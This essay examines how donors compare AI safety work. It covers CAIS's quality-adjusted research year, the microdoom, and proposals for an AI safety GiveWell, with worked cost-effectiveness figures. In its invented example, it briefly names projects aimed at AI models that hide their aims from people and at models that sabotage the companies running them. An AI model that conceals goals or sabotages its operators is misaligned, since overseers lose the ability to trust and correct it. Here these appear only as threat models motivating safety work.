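An edit to a bill and a flaw found in an auditing game have no common scale, but a donor who funds both governance and interpretability has to divide money between them, and so implicitly sets an exchange rate. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the most explicit attempt so far at a common unit, the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). CAIS had commissioned cost-effectiveness models of seven programmes that try to bring people into AI safety or move them to more useful topics, and it released the code so that others could change the assumptions.

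### How to calculate a QARY

One quality-adjusted research year (QARY) is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist is at the peak of their career, works now rather than later, and studies a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The modellers scale all other years of work up or down relative to this baseline.

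| Adjustment | What it allows for | Values CAIS used |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist-equivalence | Type of researcher | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Skill compared with the average machine learning researcher | 0.9 to 1.5 for students, 1 for professionals |
| Relevance | Importance of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | From 0 to 100; research on trojans gets 10 |
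| Productivity | Stage of career | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Timing | Delay before the research happens | 20% less for each year |
| Staying in AI | Chance that the person is still in the profession | Falls over a career |

For one person, the formula is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × sum over 60 years of (share of the year spent on research × relevance × productivity × timing × chance of staying in AI)

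A programme gets credit only for the difference between its participants' QARYs with the programme and without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that difference divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

CAIS's best result was for a $5,200 social event on machine learning safety at the NeurIPS conference. The published totals imply roughly this calculation. About 300 people attended, and the average attendee counted as 2.2 scientists because some were professors. The relevance of their later research rose by about 0.051, equivalent to each of them moving half a per cent of their work from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10. After adjustments for productivity, timing and people leaving AI, the 60 years counted as about 4.4.

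300 × 2.2 × 0.051 × 4.4 ≈ 150 QARYs

150 ÷ 0.0052 ≈ 29,000 QARYs per $1 million

The other programmes did far worse. For comparison, CAIS also estimated the value of paying a very able scientist or PhD student to study trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days and a scholarship for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
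| *Paying a PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Paying a scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

### Where the 6,000-fold spread comes from

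The social looks about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, almost entirely because it costs less per person. The figures below are approximate because they come from CAIS's rounded totals.

| | Atlas Fellowship | NeurIPS social | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $80,000 | $17 | Social, 4,600-fold |
| QARYs per participant before the last three adjustments | 28 | 7 | Atlas, 4-fold |
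| Reduction from productivity, timing and people leaving AI | 72-fold | 14-fold | Social, 5-fold |
| Final QARYs per participant | 0.4 | 0.5 | Social, slightly |

A donor who accepts the result must therefore believe that attending a social does slightly more good per person than ten days of teaching and a scholarship. CAIS counted roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee, and 0.5 QARYs equals 1,000 hours of an average scientist's research. If the true effect were a hundredth of that, the social would produce about 290 QARYs per $1 million and rank below the undergraduate stipends.

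The comparison is also unfair to Atlas, which was mainly a programme about rational thinking, because CAIS counted only its benefits to technical safety research. The organisers were too busy to check the assumptions, although CAIS says it leaned towards optimistic ones to compensate. Nobody could spend $1 million on socials at this rate, because that would take about 190 events and nearly 60,000 attendees. CAIS notes that socials scale badly and doesn't recommend dropping the other programmes.

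The choice of topic matters almost as much as cost. CAIS modelled a hypothetical prize for research on making AI systems averse to power, similar to the Trojan Detection Challenge but $15,000 cheaper. It gave the topic a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for trojan detection, and estimated a benefit of 490 QARYs instead of 26. The gain came from CAIS's opinion that power aversion is ten times as important as trojan detection.

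The timing adjustment is also a matter of opinion. CAIS argues that early work on a new topic has an outsized influence because young subfields often grow exponentially. If mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20 per cent more researchers. Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that subfield drew too many people away from other work, would not count this as a gain. Others think the most useful research will need more advanced models, so research becomes more valuable each year. An undergraduate who joins a programme today might finish a PhD in eight years. On CAIS's assumptions, six research years at that point are worth one today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, 0.23 research years at that point are worth one today. This 26-fold difference can change whether student or professional programmes rank higher.

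### Readers' objections and the modellers' replies

Several readers asked where the numbers came from. One ran the code and was surprised that a social could produce 0.5 QARYs per attendee. The same reader noticed that a calculation seemed to assume 400 attendees, when the average elsewhere was about 312. Another asked how the modellers knew that anyone had changed topic. The modellers replied that they had asked people who knew the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then applied CAIS's own relevance weights. They called this "far from a perfect process" and hoped future evaluators would survey the participants instead.

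The modellers also argued that these guesses hardly affected the ranking of the three programmes for professionals. The change in relevance varied across the programmes by a factor of about 2, while cost per participant varied by a factor of about 20 and average scientist-equivalence by a factor of about 7. The reader replied that workshops might change the research of 100 times as many people as socials do, which would reverse the order. The reader's argument is stronger, because the factor of 2 is one of the disputed guesses.

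Readers were also puzzled that one scientist could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The modellers had imagined someone ten times as able as the average researcher, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before adjusting for timing and productivity. A defender of the weights for scientists and PhD students pointed out that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD, but justifying the weights this way gives the unit some of the problems of citation counts.

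Other evaluators have since used the unit. GiveWiki's *The top AI safety bets for 2023*, a guide for donors, reports that one of its evaluators used CAIS's model to rate the NeurIPS social about 300 times as impactful as a reference video. GiveWiki left such scores out of its ranking because only two items had more than two ratings.

AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher was easier to convert. The author of the camp's assessment took the upper estimate of $30,000 and assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of fully adjusted research:

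10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 ≈ 333 QARYs per $1 million

That would put the camp level with the undergraduate stipends. A commenter who knew CAIS's method replied that the figure was much too optimistic. CAIS discounts future work by 20 per cent a year, so even an endless career adds up to only five years, and it counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. The author then valued ten years of work at 4.5, assumed that half of the newcomers would become scientists, ignored the rest, and got about 75. If the newcomers took three years to start, the total would halve to about 38.

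The estimate fell almost ninefold, although nobody had learned anything new about the camp. The author had also, in effect, given all the newcomers' research a relevance of 1. If they worked on topics that CAIS rates at 10, the estimate would return to 380. Still, the exchange shows an advantage of explicit models. Two people found the source of their disagreement in a few short comments, which they could hardly have done if both had only called the camp "promising".

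### Research years and life years

The quality-adjusted research year is named after the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. To find the quality weight for chronic pain, researchers might ask people how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with the pain. If the answer is seven, each year with the pain counts as 0.7. A treatment that raises a patient's quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years produces 2 QALYs. If the treatment costs $20,000, it costs $10,000 per QALY.

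People also argue about the weights in quality-adjusted life years, but patients can report whether their pain has eased, and researchers can compare treated patients with untreated ones in trials. The QARY measures labour rather than results, so a researcher who spends a year on a method that fails produces as many QARYs as an equally able one whose method works. The closest medical equivalent would be a quality-adjusted doctor-hour, which would count the same whether or not patients recovered.

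CAIS chose to count labour because an evaluator can check how many people a programme reached and what they went on to study. Estimating the reduction in risk directly would require strong assumptions about how research makes AI safer. Counting labour makes sense for comparing two ways of recruiting similar people. It is less useful for comparing research groups, for which CAIS suggests looking at outputs such as highly cited papers. A labour unit defined in 2023 is also a poor measure of how much research gets done now that AI agents can complete many short research tasks, because two scientists who work the same hours may direct very different numbers of agents.

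The QARY also leaves out governance almost entirely. CAIS acknowledges that the metric gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and suggests setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives some evidence of what rate people would choose. Respondents' comparisons of different achievements implied that improving American AI policy by 5 per cent was worth about as much as 13 more academics in technical AI safety, or $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. A commenter who admitted to being biased towards policy found this extremely implausible because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading laboratories.

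Relevance is the hardest part to defend because a research topic's relevance depends on a theory of how AI could cause a disaster, whereas patients can report pain without a theory of what will eventually kill them. CAIS grants that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold.

### Counting risk directly

A *microdoom* is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe. Because it measures results, it can in principle cover both research and lobbying. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates the value of one more person's career with three simple models, all of which assume that the risk from AI is above 20 per cent. If expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and each person contributes equally, one more career averts about 10 microdooms.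 A model with diminishing returns puts the figure at 49. If a tenth of the people do 90 per cent of the good, the average is 286 and the median is 31.

No one can observe a microdoom, so an estimate is only as good as the guesses behind it. Eevee (2023), in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, asked why donors have no independent guide to work on the long-term future. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, replied with two quick examples. In one, a campaign to regulate the training of frontier models has a 4 per cent chance of success, and success would lower the risk by 1 percentage point:

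0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, or 400 microdooms

In the other, the field has solved 1 per cent of the alignment problem in 3,000 person-years, and solving all of it would be half of what a good outcome requires. An average research year is then worth:

0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.0000017, or about 1.7 microdooms

So the campaign is worth about 240 research years. But Larsen added that a mistake in the regulation could make it worth −5 points instead of 1, and the campaign worth −2,000 microdooms. Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and thought ten hours of work on each would narrow the uncertainty considerably. CEvans, in the same discussion, doubted that it would, and asked what it meant for alignment to be 50 per cent of what is needed.

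Some of Larsen's guesses would improve with research. For example, Larsen could look up how often bills of a certain kind pass. But the value of the law if it passes depends on the threat model, and ten more hours of research may not improve that guess.

### Two evaluators and three projects

To see why, consider an invented example with this formula:

value = chance the threat model is right × chance the method works × chance that people adopt it × harm averted

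Dana and Omar are judging three projects of equal cost. An interpretability project would detect aims that a very capable model hides from everyone who talks to it. A control project would stop models of roughly human ability from sabotaging the companies that run them. A governance project would make companies take precautions they would otherwise skip while racing their rivals. Each project's harm averted is how far it would lower the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, if everything else went right.

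Dana thinks that hidden aims are the main danger, and Omar thinks that it is the race. They agree about everything else.

| Project | Threat model is right (Dana / Omar) | Method works | People adopt it | Harm averted | Value for Dana | Value for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 60% / 20% | 20% | 60% | 10 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Control | 40% / 40% | 50% | 50% | 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
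| Governance | 20% / 60% | 40% | 20% | 10 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Their rankings are exactly opposite, but neither has made a mistake, and serious researchers hold views like each of theirs. They already agree about adoption and how well the methods work, so more data on either might not resolve their disagreement.

Averaging their values puts interpretability first with 0.48, ahead of control with 0.40 and governance with 0.32. If a third evaluator shares Omar's view, interpretability and control tie at 0.40. The ranking depends on whom the organisers invited, and readers who see only the averages can't tell that anyone disagreed. Real experts also disagree about the other columns, by many orders of magnitude in Sempere's experiments.

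### Proposals for an independent evaluator

GiveWell recommends global health charities based on trials and on cost-effectiveness estimates that it publishes in full, so donors can change the assumptions and see how the results change. Many people have wanted something similar for AI safety. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for estimates such as how much giving $10 million to a particular organisation would lower the risk of extinction by 2035.

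AI safety had no equivalent of GiveWell, although Sempere had evaluated some organisations in 2021 and Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises large donors. People who replied to *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?* gave several reasons. One of GiveWell's studies took eight years, and a line of AI safety research can go in and out of fashion in that time. Few small donors would use the results, and large funders have little to gain from publishing their analyses. The field is also so small that evaluators would be criticising people they know. A writer known as Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year until 2021, but told Eevee that the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

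A week after Trazzi's question, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which they called early work on a GiveWell for AI safety. They began with videos because views and costs are easier to find than the results of research. Their unit, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, multiplies the time people spend watching by ratings of the audience, how well the message comes across, and how much the evaluator agrees with it. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

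Trazzi, whose short videos had scored 18, objected that the viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten and the costs by a factor of three, and gave a corrected score of 389. Abramovitch stood by the higher cost, which included the value of unpaid work. If two people can differ twentyfold in scoring videos with public view counts, they are unlikely to agree on a score for a safety method that no company has tried. But Trazzi could find the errors only because Abramovitch and Austin had published their data.

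Another trial, *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, ended without a ranking. The evaluator spent about 20 hours on more than 50 organisations and found the usual division into technical and governance work unhelpful, so sorted them instead by whether they check that AI is safe or try to make it safer. The evaluator then narrowed the second group to six that worked on superintelligent AI and were seeking donations, but was "pretty unsure" how to rank even those.

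GiveWell's own practice is a warning against taking any of these numbers literally. A commenter on microdooms quoted Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2011, while at GiveWell, that a rough estimate needs adjusting towards what is normal for charities, and that most people adjust far too little. Suppose a typical programme produces 200 QARYs per $1 million, most programmes are within a factor of 10 of that, and the estimate for the NeurIPS social could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. The standard statistical correction, on a logarithmic scale, gives the estimate this much weight:

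1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2

The 1 and the 2 are measured in factors of ten. The corrected figure is about 540, a fifth of the way from 200 to 29,000 on a logarithmic scale. The social would still look better than paying a scientist, but by a factor of 3 instead of 170.

### One measure or several

The best argument for a common unit is that donors can't avoid comparing subfields. A donor who refuses to put numbers on governance and interpretability still compares them when deciding how much to give each. Writing down the assumptions also lets other people find mistakes, and may reveal that a donor values the same thing differently in two decisions.

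A common unit is most useful for comparisons in which the disputed weights cancel out. CAIS estimated that cutting $75,000 in prizes from the NeurIPS workshop would reduce its benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. By that estimate, the extra $75,000 bought 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, while the remaining $35,000 bought about 7,000 per $1 million. Someone who thinks CAIS overrates the relevance of the workshop's topics by a factor of ten can divide all of these numbers by ten and still conclude that the extra prize money was less efficient than the rest of the spending. This conclusion depends on CAIS's guess about how many people would come without the extra prize money, but the organisers could test that guess by running a workshop with smaller prizes.

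The weights don't cancel in choices between subfields, so separate measures are easier to defend. Interpretability teams can compete in auditing games, and control researchers can measure how much harm gets past a safeguard. For governance, *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* recommends that donors and grantees agree on written indicators before a grant is paid. The grantee gives each indicator a probability, and the donor scores them once a year. This would help with cases like the project that presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. The indicators still need to be chosen carefully. One adviser to donors recalls an organisation reporting that it had placed someone who wrote a memo for the National Security Council. About a week before that report, the administration had done the opposite of what the memo advised.

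Forecasts can extend this approach to unfunded proposals. In FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an AI system ran an average of 78 searches on each of a set of AI safety proposals and estimated the chance that the proposal would achieve one stated outcome. The probabilities are on the same scale for every subfield, but the outcomes aren't equally valuable. For example, a 90 per cent chance of finishing a paper may be worth less than a 10 per cent chance of changing a law. FutureSearch warns against reading the forecasts as judgments of the work.

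Measuring each subfield separately also has problems. Eevee suggested that evaluators could judge things like research quality without taking a side on threat models. A commenter replied that recommendations for each subfield would make sense, but asked how many subfields had an agreed standard of quality. Interpretability does not have one. A donor could also pick the best group in every subfield and still put most of the money into the wrong subfield.

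One reply to Trazzi suggests combining the two approaches by estimating each project's value separately for each view of the risk. For the invented projects above, an evaluator would publish 1.2 for interpretability, 1.0 for control and 0.8 for governance, each assuming that its threat model is right. Dana and Omar could then apply their own percentages. They would still fund different projects, but new evidence could change their decisions even if they still disagreed about the threat. If an auditing game showed that the interpretability method had a 5 per cent chance of working instead of 20, its value for Dana would drop from 0.72 to 0.18, and Dana would fund control instead.
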